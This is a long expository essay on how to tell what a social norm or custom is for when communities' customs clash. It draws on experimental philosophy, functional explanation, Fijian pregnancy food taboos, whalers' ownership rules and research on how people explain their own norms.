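| 1A | 145 lay people in the US | The current one (χ² = 149.01) | Not significant (χ² = 0.04) |
| 1B | 150 lawyers and law students in Brazil | The current one (χ² = 29.74) | Not significant (χ² = 0.17) |
| 2A | 145 lay people in the US | The majority's (χ² = 40.95) | Not significant (χ² = 1.08) |
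| 2B | 101 people with legal training in Brazil | The majority's (χ² = 14.84) | Good goals favored (χ² = 7.34) |

The χ² figures show how hard it would be to explain a difference by chance. Because they also grow with the number of answers, they aren't effect sizes in the usual sense and don't show how many points on the scale each factor was worth.

People treated Lord Bacon's rule and his wall almost identically, which suggests that they don't have a special concept of purpose for rules. The preference for the majority's goal shows that the founders' aim still mattered when no later practice competed with it. The lay participants in Study 2A on average agreed even with the minority's goal, so they seem to have thought that a rule can have several purposes at once.

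Study 2B is the exception. The lawyers accepted a minority's goal as a purpose of the rule if it was morally good and rejected it if it was bad. Almeida and colleagues suggest that lawyers bring in morality when a legal decision depends on the answer, but the lay people were American and the lawyers Brazilian, so the difference could also be cultural. If they are right, this should worry anyone who plans to use a norm's purpose to settle a dispute.

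*From Artifacts to Human Lives* (Prinzing, Rose and colleagues, 2025) reports three larger studies, with 13,720 observations from 3,430 participants. The studies covered artifacts, social institutions, animals, body parts, sacred objects and human lives. In the first, participants read that something was or wasn't created for a certain use, and that people did or didn't use it that way now.

Present use and original design both mattered in all six domains, but by different amounts. For institutions, such as a candy company, present use raised agreement by about 3.1 points on a seven-point scale and original design by about 2.0. For sacred objects, original design raised agreement by about 3.2 points and present use by only 1.0.

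A second study varied whether the use was morally good and whether the thing served it effectively. Effectiveness raised agreement by roughly 0.5 to 1.5 points, depending on the domain. Morality had a very small effect overall, even for judgments about the purpose of a human life.

The third study helped explain the contrast between companies and sacred objects. In the first study, a god had made the sacred object and humans used it, so Prinzing and colleagues added stories in which humans made the object and a god used it. When the god was the maker, the god's aim was worth about 2.7 points and the human users' aim 0.7. When humans were the makers, the two aims counted about equally (1.9 points for the god's and 1.8 for the humans'). For companies, the owner's aim outweighed the other party's whether the owner had founded the company (3.0 points against 1.3) or taken control of it later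 (3.5 against 0.9). People seem to give extra weight to the aim of whoever has authority over a thing. But swapping the roles made little difference for ordinary artifacts or human lives, so authority can't be the whole explanation.

An adviser can use these experiments to predict how people will probably understand a claim about purpose. Almeida and colleagues argue that this understanding matters for law, because rules can guide people only if people understand them, though other considerations may outweigh this one. The same applies to customs. If an adviser tells people from A that their custom is for feeding servants, because that is how it began, many will think the adviser is mistaken.

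Ordinary usage can't settle which sense of "purpose" a method for resolving conflicts should use. Neither team tested customs. The researchers told participants what the makers and users wanted, but finding that out is most of the difficulty with a real custom. Also, nobody owns a table manner the way siblings own a candy company. If authority matters as much as Prinzing and colleagues suspect, some arguments about what a custom is for may be about who gets to speak for the community.

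### The plate in four senses

Suppose we somehow know the following about A. Guests first left food so the household's servants could eat it. The custom has since kept members used to eating less than they want. Families with this habit do better in bad harvests and pass the custom on, though nobody has noticed the connection. Members today say they leave food to reassure the host. The most attractive purpose that fits the custom reasonably well is showing consideration for whoever provided the meal.

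A guest from A is now eating at B's table, where finishing the food thanks the cook, who is sitting there.

| Sense of "purpose" | What leaving food is for | Result at B's table |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' aim | Feeding the servants | B's host has no servants, so the conflict is false: finish the food |
| Function | Keeping members used to eating less | The guest is still a member of A, so the conflict is true |
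| Present understanding | Reassuring the host | The host doesn't need it, so the conflict is false: finish the food |
| Best justification | Showing consideration for the host | Finishing the food does this too, so the norms hardly conflict |

Even the true conflict is mild, since one dinner abroad will hardly ruin a lifelong habit. If the purpose is the norm's best justification, the result comes from Dworkin's third stage. Once the interpreter decides that A's norm is for showing consideration, the norm itself seems to require a clean plate at B's table. Describing the purpose broadly again removes the conflict, but, as with Simmonds's hats, showing consideration doesn't explain why A has this custom and not another.

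Three of the four senses favor finishing the food, but they would favor different choices at other dinners. If B's host did have servants who ate the leftovers, leaving food would serve the founders' aim. The guest would then have a reason to leave some, even though nobody in A remembers that reason.

### Which sense interest analysis needs

In interest analysis, the question is what each community now has at stake if its norm gives way in this particular case. A founding aim that members have since forgotten is therefore a poor answer. Here, if B's servants go without a potato, A's members lose nothing they care about.

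Members' present understanding of a custom is the best place to start, because it identifies a loss they would recognize. It also helps establish whom and where a norm covers, which Brilmayer thought legislatures had seldom considered. The legislators who passed Colorado's guest statute can't tell us whether they meant it to cover two New Yorkers, but an adviser can ask people in A whether they would mind one of their own clearing a plate abroad. The adviser also doesn't have to decide which community's values are better, which Currie thought courts should refuse to do.

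Function still matters, because a community can lose something without noticing. A's members only ever talked about reassuring hosts, but if they gave up their habit, they might suffer in the next bad harvest. Some functions don't deserve protection, though. Peasants who learn that their rules of courtesy mainly keep them subordinate may want to drop the rules. One reasonable compromise is to count a function as a community's purpose only if members who knew about it would want to keep the norm for that reason. This resembles the test Dworkin accepted for artists, and it requires some of the same guesswork.

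Defenders of interest analysis have good reasons not to identify a custom's purpose by surveying members. Some already rely on best justification, as in their reply to Brilmayer. *Speaking in a Judicial Voice* quotes Currie's advice to look for a more moderate reading of a state's policy. That advice also supports relying on best justification, because it refers to the state's "legitimate purpose". A survey can't show which purposes are legitimate or which readings are moderate. And if a community's members thought that everyone on earth should leave food, a survey would give the community a stake in every dinner, however little the dinner had to do with them.

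Members may also disagree with one another or misreport their own reasons. In a community like Dworkin's at the start of his story, they may have no view about a custom's purpose. If the people of A say only that leaving food is what one does, an adviser has to look for a function, supply a justification, or consider that the custom may have no purpose.

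## Can a norm's purpose be inferred from what it does?

If the people of A can't say why they leave food on the plate, an adviser can still look at the effects of doing so. Functional reconstruction means inferring a norm's purpose from its effects and from what keeps it in place. It can uncover benefits that the people following the norm never knew about. For example, Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, describe Native American cooks who added lye, ash or lime to maize. This frees niacin, a vitamin the body can't otherwise get from maize, and so protects people who live mainly on maize from pellagra, a deficiency disease.

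### From effects to a function

The procedure has four steps:

1. List the norm's effects, including harmful ones and effects on outsiders.
2. Find out who gains and who loses from each effect.
3. Identify what keeps the norm in place, such as who teaches it, who punishes breaches and what happens to people who ignore it.
4. Test the proposed function against rivals, including the possibility that the effect is an accident.

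In A, leaving food wastes some of the hosts' money but also reassures them. If hosts stop inviting guests who finish everything, the reassurance from leftovers helps keep the custom going.

The third step is easy to skip. *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (Williams, Coskuner and colleagues, 2004), a set of graduate seminar notes with a teacher's comments, discusses a cereal commercial's claim that children who eat breakfast do better in school. A student objected that social class explained the result. The teacher answered that even a real benefit would only be an effect of breakfast. To explain breakfast by its function, someone would have to show that doing well in school leads children to keep eating it.

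### Elster's conditions and Cohen's reply

In 1979 the social theorist Jon Elster listed five conditions for explaining a practice by its function for some group:

1. The function is an effect of the practice.
2. The effect benefits the group.
3. The people who carry on the practice don't intend the effect.
4. The group doesn't recognize the effect, or at least doesn't recognize that the practice causes it.
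5. The effect keeps the practice going through a feedback loop that passes through the group.

Conditions 3 and 4 limit the list to latent functions. Anyone looking for a norm's purpose can drop them, because a benefit may sustain a norm whether or not members notice it. The fifth condition, the feedback loop, is the hard one. Elster complained that social scientists usually presume it. They find that a practice helps some group and then write as if this benefit explained the practice.

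Elster did accept this kind of explanation for firms in a competitive market. Firms with unprofitable habits go bankrupt, so the survivors tend to have profitable ones, even if their managers adopted them for other reasons. Customs are rarely eliminated so quickly, but their effects could still help them persist in several ways. Families that keep a useful custom may raise more children, who keep it too. People may copy their more successful neighbors. Or those who benefit from a norm may punish people who break it. Each of these explanations requires different evidence.

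The philosopher G. A. Cohen built his defense of Marx's theory of history on functional explanation. According to Wolff's *Gerald Allan Cohen* (2011), Cohen argued that a society's legal rights exist because they protect the economic power that some people already have. Elster objected that such explanations seem to assume that history has a goal, or that some outside agency guides it. Cohen replied that Darwinian biology also explains traits by their usefulness, without assuming that nature has purposes.

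Cohen also separated why something exists from how it came to exist. In a passage that Williams and colleagues quote, he says that we can correctly explain a giraffe's long neck by its usefulness for the animal's diet without saying how that usefulness produced the neck. Evidence for such an explanation can come from parallel cases. If many unrelated peoples who eat reef fish forbade pregnant women to eat the most poisonous kinds, and peoples with safe fish had no such rule, poison would probably explain the taboo even if nobody knew how it arose.

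This seems right, but such comparisons can mislead. The seminar student who objected to the breakfast claim also worried that researchers who collect matching cases would be explaining spurious correlations. Neighboring peoples, for example, may share a custom because they share ancestors. A reviewer of Cohen's book in The New York Review of Books objected instead that once we have Darwin's explanation, we no longer need to mention the function of long necks, only how differences in neck length affected earlier giraffes' survival and reproduction.

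On that view, a function is a placeholder for a mechanism that somebody still has to find. That can be enough for an adviser, who mainly needs to know whether anyone would lose something if the norm were set aside. But sometimes nobody finds the mechanism. Wolff reports that after finishing the book, Cohen no longer knew how to tell whether Marx's theory was true.

### Poisonous fish in Fiji

The Henrichs studied a case where a mechanism is easier to look for. They worked in three villages on Yasawa, an outer island of Fiji, where reef fish are the main source of protein. Some of these fish carry ciguatera toxins, which come from a microscopic organism living on seaweed. The toxins build up along the food chain, so large predators are often the most dangerous. Poisoning can cause diarrhea and neurological symptoms lasting for months. The toxins can also harm a fetus and pass into breast milk.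 Of 60 randomly chosen adults, 58 percent remembered at least one episode of fish poisoning.

The researchers gave mothers a list of 17 foods and asked which were taboo during pregnancy and breastfeeding. More than 87 percent of the 70 women who answered about pregnancy named each of the five marine animals the researchers had listed as toxic: rock cod, barracuda, moray eel, shark and sea turtle. Fewer than 5 percent named yams, cassava, fruit or any of four other foods. Roughly 13 to 37 percent named octopus, porcupine fish, freshwater eels, land meat and spices.

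Protection from poison therefore fits the ban well under the boundary test that courts applied to guest statutes. A general dislike of the forbidden foods would fit it poorly, because villagers regularly eat all of them at other times and prize turtle and moray eel.

The Henrichs then asked 75 women about their reproductive histories, which included 269 pregnancies, and calculated how often the women had had fish poisoning in different periods of their adult lives.

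| Period | Poisonings per year |
|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 7.0% |
| Pregnant | 4.3% |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 4.8% |
| Breastfeeding | 2.7% |

The table lists the last 28 weeks of pregnancy separately because many women feel sick early in pregnancy and avoid all fish then, taboo or not. The rate in those last 28 weeks is about 30 percent below normal, which is the reduction the Henrichs report for pregnancy in their summary. The rate is almost 40 percent below normal over the whole pregnancy and about 60 percent below normal during breastfeeding.

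The Henrichs acknowledge that these figures don't decisively show that the taboos prevent poisoning. They wanted to compare women who keep the taboos with women who don't, but almost everyone reported the same ones. They instead compared women who were pregnant or nursing with the same women at other times, but a woman's life also changes in many other ways during those periods. They point out that breastfeeding women need more calories and report craving fish, yet have the lowest rate of poisoning.

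That low rate is also slightly hard for their account to explain. Women report fewer taboos while breastfeeding than while pregnant: only a slim majority still avoid shark, and most no longer avoid turtle. If the taboos alone determined the rate of poisoning, we would expect it to be higher during breastfeeding than during pregnancy. The Henrichs suggest that a woman's resistance to toxins improves after she gives birth. This could explain why the rate is lower than in pregnancy, but not why it is so far below the rate for the rest of adult life. The remaining taboos, or something else about breastfeeding, may explain that.

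### Is there a feedback loop?

The women had mostly learned the taboos from other people. When the Henrichs asked 44 of them how they had learned, most mentioned mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law, almost a third mentioned elders, and almost a quarter mentioned *yalewa vuku*, or "wise women", whom villagers respect for their knowledge of medicine, birth and child care. Fewer than 5 percent mentioned direct experience or observation. Villagers largely agreed about who the wise women were. One received 60 nominations, nearly twice as many as anyone else, and women tended to get more nominations if they were older or had a reputation for knowing medicinal plants.

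In *Electronic Supplementary Information (ESM) for The Evolution of Cultural Adaptations*, Henrich and Henrich explain how this sort of learning could maintain useful taboos that nobody understands. Suppose a place has 20 possible foods besides its staple, 10 worth eating and 10 worth avoiding. Each good food people eat makes them slightly more likely to have the health and success that lead others to copy them, and each bad food makes this slightly less likely. Over generations, the population will move toward eating the good foods and avoiding the bad ones. People will make the most mistakes about the foods that matter least.

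This is the kind of feedback loop Elster asked for. Avoiding poison improves women's health, healthier and more successful women attract more imitators, and the imitators adopt the taboo. Most learning can still happen within families, since a daughter who learns the standard taboos from her mother has little reason to change them. Occasional learning from respected women outside the family corrects the errors that would otherwise accumulate.

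The Fijian evidence supports only part of the loop. It shows that women learn from respected elders, but not that avoiding toxic fish helped those elders become respected. The Henrichs say in a note that their account requires learners to pick out women with more useful ideas and practices. But villagers might admire a woman for her age and knowledge of herbs, regardless of what she ate while pregnant.

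Copying successful people can also spread useless habits. The supplement gives the example of someone who wants to imitate the best hunter in the group but can't tell whether his success comes from his arrows, his early rising, his prayers or his taste for carrots. Such a learner may sensibly copy all of these. An investigator who finds that a custom came from successful people therefore can't assume that the custom made them successful.

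### Taboos without the benefit

Freshwater eels aren't toxic, but a minority of the Fijian women said they were taboo. The Henrichs think these women had extended the rule about moray eels to a similar animal. The 55 adults they asked to compare various creatures judged the two kinds of eel to be much alike. The Henrichs also predicted that women who avoided freshwater eels would know the standard taboos less well, since people with poor information need to guess more. Those women agreed with the majority about the other foods 87 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for the other women (one-tailed p = 0.016).

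Octopus may be taboo because it is hard to classify. Of 140 adults, 44 percent called squid and octopus a kind of fish, while 39 percent put them with other animals. The Henrichs suggest that people are wary of creatures that fit no familiar category because they can't infer much about such creatures. About a fifth of the women avoided land meat, which almost always meant pork. The Henrichs attribute this partly to a general human caution about meat, which can carry parasites and disease.

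The explanation of the eel taboo made a prediction that could have failed. This matters because a critic might say that the approach can explain any taboo, as an adaptation if the forbidden food is poisonous and as a by-product if it's harmless. The octopus explanation is weaker, because the survey shows that octopus is hard to classify but not that people avoid it for that reason.

If a pregnant Fijian guest's forbidden foods include both eels, someone advising her would need to consider each taboo separately, because the adviser can't infer anything about one taboo from the function of the other.

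### The taboos of northeastern Madagascar

The Henrichs looked for a function in a favorable case, since they already suspected that fish poisoning was a threat, and it would be especially harmful during pregnancy. Golden and Comaroff (2015), in *The human health and conservation relevance of food taboos in northeastern Madagascar*, asked whether the value of a whole local taboo system for health and wildlife could be measured. They combined quantitative comparisons with people's stories about how the taboos began, where anyone remembered them.

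Golden and Comaroff found that the taboos may have limited value for conservation but probably protect people from allergies, toxins and diseases carried by animals. Some origin stories describe symptoms that followed when someone broke a taboo. The researchers concluded that concern for health and personal security was a significant reason for keeping the taboos. They also describe the system as a moral framework that people use to protect themselves spiritually and culturally as well as physically.

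The origin stories, a kind of evidence the Fijian study mostly lacked, suggest that people in Madagascar recognize some of the benefits, which would make those functions manifest. But a story about someone who fell ill after eating an animal doesn't show that the animal caused the illness. Even if the system as a whole protects health, a particular taboo within it may not.

Conservation can be an effect of a food taboo without being its function. *Food taboos and animal conservation*, a systematic review, describes taboos as an important factor in conserving animal species. It found 50 cases of taboos on "heavy" animals, which mainly women avoided during pregnancy or menstruation or after childbirth. People thought many of these animals could cause infections. A woman who refuses tortoise because she fears an allergic reaction also spares the tortoise. But conservation isn't the taboo's function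 unless the survival of tortoises somehow encourages people to keep the taboo.

Comparisons between societies can also suggest a function that a particular community's norm doesn't have. *Antenatal Food Avoidances in Madagascar Suggest an Evolutionary Link Between Subsistence Patterns* cites a meta-analysis that found pregnancy taboos in farming societies mostly target carbohydrates, because people fear a difficult delivery. Taboos in non-farming societies follow a different pattern. One interpretation is that recent changes in diet have made babies larger and births harder.

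This is the kind of parallel evidence that Cohen recommended, but Yasawa doesn't fit the pattern. Its villagers grow yams and cassava as staples, and fewer than 5 percent of the women reported a pregnancy taboo on either. One exception doesn't refute a general tendency, but an adviser who knew only the tendency would misunderstand a guest from Yasawa.

### Whalers and the welfare of the group

The legal scholar Robert Ellickson made the much broader claim that members of close-knit groups develop norms that maximize the group's total welfare in its everyday dealings. He considered a group close-knit if informal power is spread widely among its members and they can easily learn how others have behaved. If he is right, an investigator who finds such a group has good reason to expect its norms to serve the members' common welfare, even before studying any particular norm.

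Ellickson tested the idea on whalers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, who often had to decide which of two crews owned a whale. They used different rules for different kinds of whale.

| Whalers' rule | Who owned the whale | Kind of whale |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-fish, loose-fish | The crew whose line held it | Right whales, which were relatively slow |
| Iron-holds-the-whale | The crew that first harpooned it, as long as they kept up the chase | Sperm whales, which were faster and swam in groups |
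| Split ownership | The crew that killed it, but whoever found it on the beach got a reward | Finback whales, which sank when they died and washed ashore later |

The rules seem well suited to the animals. A crew could usually keep hold of a slow whale, and everyone could see whose line was attached. With sperm whales, a crew did better to harpoon several quickly and come back for them, but this worked only if other crews left the harpooned whales alone. Dead finbacks sank, so a crew could not stay attached to them. The reward gave people on shore a reason to report a carcass, while the crew kept enough of the value to make hunting worthwhile.

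These rules are much easier to explain once we know what they were. If sperm whalers had used the fast-fish rule, someone could have praised it for preventing arguments about how long a chase had lasted. The objection that such explanations are fitted to the rules afterwards is serious because "welfare" includes bigger catches, fewer quarrels and less effort spent watching one another, and an investigator can usually find one of these that a given rule improves.

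Ellickson's account would be more convincing if someone used it to predict rules they hadn't yet seen. They could study the animals, boats and equipment of another fishery, write down which rule should prevail, and only then look at what the crews did. The account already has some support because the whalers' rules varied with the kind of whale, which is harder to explain by accident than a single rule would be. But three rules are a small sample, and whalers who sailed from the same ports could have learned from one another.

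The whalers' rules also did not limit the total number of whales killed. Ellickson's hypothesis concerns the welfare of the group's own members, so harm to outsiders doesn't count against it. This matters when settling a clash between communities, because a norm may serve one community well by harming another.

### Rules that serve the people who can enforce them

Manvir Singh, Richard Wrangham and Luke Glowacki argued in 2017 that rules reflect the competing interests of the people subject to them and how well each side can enforce the rules it prefers. Some rules benefit nearly everyone, because nearly everyone has an interest in enforcing them. When interests diverge, they predicted that rules would favor whoever has more power.

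The self-interest account partly overlaps with Ellickson's. Ellickson expected norms to maximize welfare in groups where informal power is widely spread, and in those groups no small faction can impose a rule on the rest. The two accounts differ when power is unequal. A rule that costs women and children more than it gives men would fail to maximize welfare, but the self-interest account predicts such a rule if men do the enforcing.

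*Food taboos* (Meyer-Rochow, 2009), a review of examples from several continents, suggests that taboos in mid-west Nigeria mainly serve the strongest section of society, especially men. Parents there usually kept meat and eggs from children, saying these foods would make the children steal. The elderly ate the thighs and gizzards of ducks, and children got the lower legs or sometimes the head. Men had fewer taboos than women.

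The stated reason is hard to believe, and the distribution of duck meat suggests another. But showing that elders benefit doesn't establish that their benefit keeps the taboo going, which Elster's fifth condition requires even of selfish functions. Meyer-Rochow has some evidence of enforcement from the Orang Asli, the aboriginal peoples of West Malaysia, whose men were always ready to remind younger women and children of the dangers of breaking food taboos. If those men also ate better as a result, there would be a plausible feedback loop.

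The poison account explains the Fijian taboos better than the self-interest account does. Self-interest is a possible motive because other people can eat more turtle and moray eel, both prized foods, when a pregnant woman gives them up. But women mostly learn the taboos from other women, many of whom are relatives with an interest in the baby's health. The taboos also follow toxicity closely, and most women stop avoiding turtle after they give birth. Greedy relatives would have no obvious reason to start sharing it then, especially since nursing mothers need more food. Still, a mother-in-law might want both to protect the baby and to have more of the food herself.

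Taboos on powerful people also test the idea that people shape norms to serve their own interests. *Why do religious leaders observe costly prohibitions?* found that shamans in all four regions it covered on Siberut, an Indonesian island, had to avoid eels, flounders, gibbons, one kind of squirrel and white simakobu monkeys. If shamans can shape the rules, it seems odd that they gave up so many kinds of food. Perhaps their sacrifice makes others trust them, or perhaps other people have more power over the rules. Either explanation would fit the self-interest account, so an investigator would need separate evidence about trust and enforcement.

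Meyer-Rochow's examples from Kiriwina, in Papua New Guinea, are no easier to interpret. In the north, chiefs may eat only fried or roasted food. In the south, only village chiefs may eat flatfish and stingrays. The northern rule looks like a burden and the southern one like a privilege, though both concern men of the same rank.

Meyer-Rochow also argues that all of these taboos share a function, because any food taboo that a group accepts as its own helps to hold the group together and maintain its identity. That may be true, but it can't explain why a group forbids stingray and not pork, or why the rule applies to chiefs. If a taboo's only purpose were to protect group identity, the community could use a different taboo instead.

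### Can an unnoticed function give a community a stake?

*Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* observes that the purposes social scientists find in practices generally belong to a society or group, not to individuals. Émile Durkheim, for instance, held that the division of labor exists to promote social solidarity, though few people choose a trade for that reason. Williams and colleagues note Elster's complaint about "action in search of an actor", which applies when a theory includes a purpose but nobody who has it. Interest analysis requires that someone would lose something if the norm gave way, so it matters who that is.

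The Fijian fish taboos serve the interests of pregnant women and their children, who would be worse off if the fish poisoned them, whether or not they knew why it was forbidden. People can have an interest in something they have never heard of, as maize eaters had in niacin.

However, their interest comes from the harm they would suffer, not from the role that avoiding it plays in keeping the taboo going. Cohen imagined an air force whose suicide flights inspire reckless young people to enlist and carry on the flights. The inspiration explains why the practice persists, so it is a function in the sense used here. But nobody need benefit from it, so no adviser should protect the flights for the sake of future recruitment.

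Conversely, people can benefit from a norm even if the benefit doesn't help sustain it. Suppose leaving food happened to protect guests in A from some illness, but the custom would have survived anyway. Guests who finished their food would still lose that protection. The feedback loop matters for deciding what a norm is for, and is evidence that the benefit is lasting and not a coincidence. But an adviser who only wants to know whether a guest will be harmed tonight doesn't need to establish that the loop exists.

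The previous compromise, which counted a function only if members who knew about it would want to keep the norm for that reason, is hard to apply when members' interests differ. Mothers on Yasawa would presumably endorse a rule that protects their babies. But if the Nigerian taboos serve the elderly and men, those groups might endorse them while women and children objected. Treating the strongest group's answer as the community's would let the people who benefit from a rule decide whether it deserves protection. An adviser should at least ask the people it harms.

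Suppose a pregnant woman from Yasawa is the guest of people who expect visitors to thank the cook by eating whatever is served. If the cook serves barracuda from a tropical reef, the fish could poison her, so the function of her taboo is at stake and the conflict is true. If the barracuda comes from water free of ciguatera, or the dish is freshwater eel, that function isn't at stake. The adviser therefore has to ask where the fish came from, although neither norm includes that condition. Even when the conflict is true, the guest needs to avoid poison, not observe the taboo for its own sake, so the cook could remove the conflict by serving chicken.

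The possible mistakes also differ in severity here. An adviser who wrongly relies on the incomplete evidence that the taboos prevent poisoning will disappoint a cook, while one who wrongly dismisses it may endanger a fetus. That difference is a good reason to act on a function that nobody has fully established. It doesn't apply to the potato on the plate in A, where neither mistake would do much harm and the adviser would do better to ask the guest whether clearing the plate would bother her.

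## Do members know what their norms are for?

An adviser who asks the guest from A whether clearing her plate would bother her is relying on member testimony, which is what people who live under a norm say it is for. Members are worth asking because they usually know better than an outside theorist what they would mind losing. A purpose that nobody in A would recognize, even after hearing it explained, is a weak reason to tell B that A has a stake in the dinner. The Fijian fish taboos are an exception because they protect people from poison, but few table manners protect against anything so definite.

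Members are more reliable on some questions about a norm than on others. A member is the best available source on what she cares about, but she has no special knowledge of why the norm has lasted. She may also be wrong about why she follows it and what her neighbors think of it.

### Explaining one's own behavior

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a test, disguised as a consumer survey, in which 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it.

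In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later did a word-association task. Memorizing the pairs doubled the frequency of related answers, such as naming Tide as a detergent, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students still remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide."

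Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain a response work out what would plausibly cause it, often using theories their culture supplies, rather than remembering what did cause it. The best evidence is that people who had only read a description of an experiment guessed much the same wrong causes as the participants gave. On this account, people are sometimes right, but only because the real cause happens to be plausible.

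The experiments have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A student who credited her mother's detergent may have named a real cause, perhaps a more important one than the word pair. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptical readings of the stocking experiment misunderstand what introspection is supposed to report.

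The results are also less damaging to testimony about customs than they look. Suppose a woman in A says that she leaves food to reassure the host, but she is only repeating what people in A say. Her answer is then poor evidence of her own mental processes. But if the adviser wants to know how the community now understands the norm, a stock explanation that everyone in A learns is what they are looking for.

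The adviser could check the members' answer by describing the custom to people who have never been to A and asking them to guess its purpose. If these outsiders also say "to reassure the host", the members may only be giving the answer anyone would find plausible. If the outsiders guess something else and the members agree with one another, the members probably know something the outsiders don't.

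### "I just know it's wrong"

Sometimes members give no reason for a norm. *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) describes people who stubbornly keep a moral judgment they can't support. In its best-known story, a brother and sister on vacation decide to have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. About 30 American undergraduates judged the story, and an interviewer challenged their reasons for objecting, mainly by pointing out that the story ruled out harm. The share who said the siblings' behavior was OK rose from 20 to 32 percent. Many of the rest said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong."

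Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* that the students had reasons but had stopped giving them. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The claim that sex would not damage the siblings' relationship averaged about 25, and the claim that it would have no bad consequences for them or those close to them averaged 20.

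They then repeated the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved. None of those who heard the interviewer's counterargument changed their minds, but the disapproving students' average number of listed reasons fell from about 2 to 0.3. Fifteen of them at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. Yet none of the 21 believed the siblings would escape bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume no harm.

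A third study looked for people who really had no reason for disapproving. Of 53 students, 14 accepted that the story was harmless and thought breaking a norm for fun is wrong only if it hurts someone. Four of the 14 had disapproved of the siblings anyway. After interviews, only one of the four still disapproved without resolving the contradiction.

McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, think this goes too far. They report that Royzman's criteria wrongly exclude people about half the time. People readily endorse a reason that a researcher offers, so their endorsement doesn't show that the reason was behind their judgment. The paper's own studies covered Chinese students, Indians and people mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. Participants read stories about, for example, eating meat from a corpse or pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five others. The researchers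 counted participants as dumbfounded if they chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Between 9 and 38 percent did so for any one story. About half of the 42 Chinese students and 181 Indians who read four stories did so at least once.

These figures may be too high. Participants who claimed to have a reason had to type it on the next page, so anyone who wanted to finish quickly could do so by saying they couldn't think of one. Still, it would be surprising if everyone could explain every moral judgment. McHugh and colleagues suggest that people rarely discuss taboos, and so learn that an act is wrong without learning why. If so, an adviser should expect members to be least able to explain some of the norms they feel most strongly about.

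Both sides' results are a reason not to argue with informants. An interviewer who keeps saying "but the host wouldn't mind" may get members of A to withdraw a reason they still believe. An interviewer also needs to ask a follow-up question when an informant says "it's just wrong." In Royzman's interviews, six students who first said something like this then explained that incest breaks a rule they consider binding in itself. If a member of A thinks leaving food breaks a rule of this kind, she will probably think the rule still applies at a foreign table, which is important for the adviser to know.

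### Mistaking the familiar for the right

Americans who give roses on Valentine's Day may explain the custom by saying that roses are beautiful. Tworek and Cimpian (2016) attribute it largely to commerce, because sellers needed a flower they could import in bulk from countries with milder Februaries. They argue that people rely too much on a thing's features when they explain a custom, because those features come to mind more easily than its history or circumstances. Such an explanation makes the custom seem inevitable, which then leads people to think it is good.

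In the first study, 122 American adults rated 15 explanations that appealed to built-in features, such as the idea that toothpaste is mint-flavored because of something about mint or toothpaste. They also read reports of common behavior, including how much pizza Americans eat, and said whether things should be that way. People who rated the built-in explanations more highly tended to approve more of what is common (r = 0.30). The relationship held after the researchers adjusted for education, a measure of intelligence, political views and belief that the world is just. The correlation is modest and accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in approval.

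Later experiments changed the explanations to see whether approval would change too. In one, described by the University of Illinois News Bureau, adults read that paper money is rectangular by historical accident, or that people give flowers on Valentine's Day because florists advertised well. They became less likely to think the current practice is good or should continue.

This complicates the earlier proposal to count only those functions that members would endorse if they knew about them. Someone has to tell members about a function, and how it is described may change whether they endorse it. People in A may decide that leaving food is pointless if they hear that they do it because their great-grandparents had servants to feed, but they may want to keep the habit if they hear that it is a form of self-control. A careful adviser would try more than one description and see whether the answers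 agree. People may hold on to a custom they love more firmly than to their approval of rectangular money, so the description may influence them less.

### Asking about other people

Members can know what they themselves believe and still misjudge what others in their community believe. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance when many members make the same mistake. In a 1993 study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students thought the average student was more comfortable with campus drinking habits than they themselves were. A student could report a norm accepting heavy drinking and be right that people behaved as if it existed, while overestimating how many supported it.

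Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, distinguish pluralistic ignorance from preference falsification, in which people misrepresent their own preferences. An interviewer needs to know which is happening. If members of A are honest but misinformed about each other, the interviewer can ask each of them only about her own view and add up the answers. If they are hiding their views, that won't work, and they may need anonymity before they say anything useful.

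The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has developed questions that help with this. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild* explains, she understands norms as rules that people prefer to follow on certain conditions. The conditions concern what they expect others to do (empirical expectations) and what they expect others to think they should do (normative expectations). Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014), in *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, use this theory to guide the measurement of norms, with child marriage as their main example. For leaving food, an interviewer following this approach could ask:

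1. Do you leave food when you are a guest?
2. Do you think guests should leave food?
3. Out of ten people here, how many leave food?
4. Out of ten people here, how many think guests should leave food?
5. Would you still leave food if the others stopped doing it, or if they stopped minding?

A gap between the answers to questions 2 and 4 reveals pluralistic ignorance. If three people in ten think guests should leave food, but most people guess that eight in ten do, the norm rests largely on a mistaken belief about what others think. The interviewer can pay people for accurate guesses, because the survey provides the correct answers.

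Question 5, on conditional preference, is especially useful when communities meet. Someone who leaves food only because the people at the table expect it has no reason to do so in B, where nobody expects it. If she would leave food whatever others did or thought, she has some other reason for doing it. Her answer helps show whether she would keep following the norm in another community, though it doesn't identify the norm's purpose.

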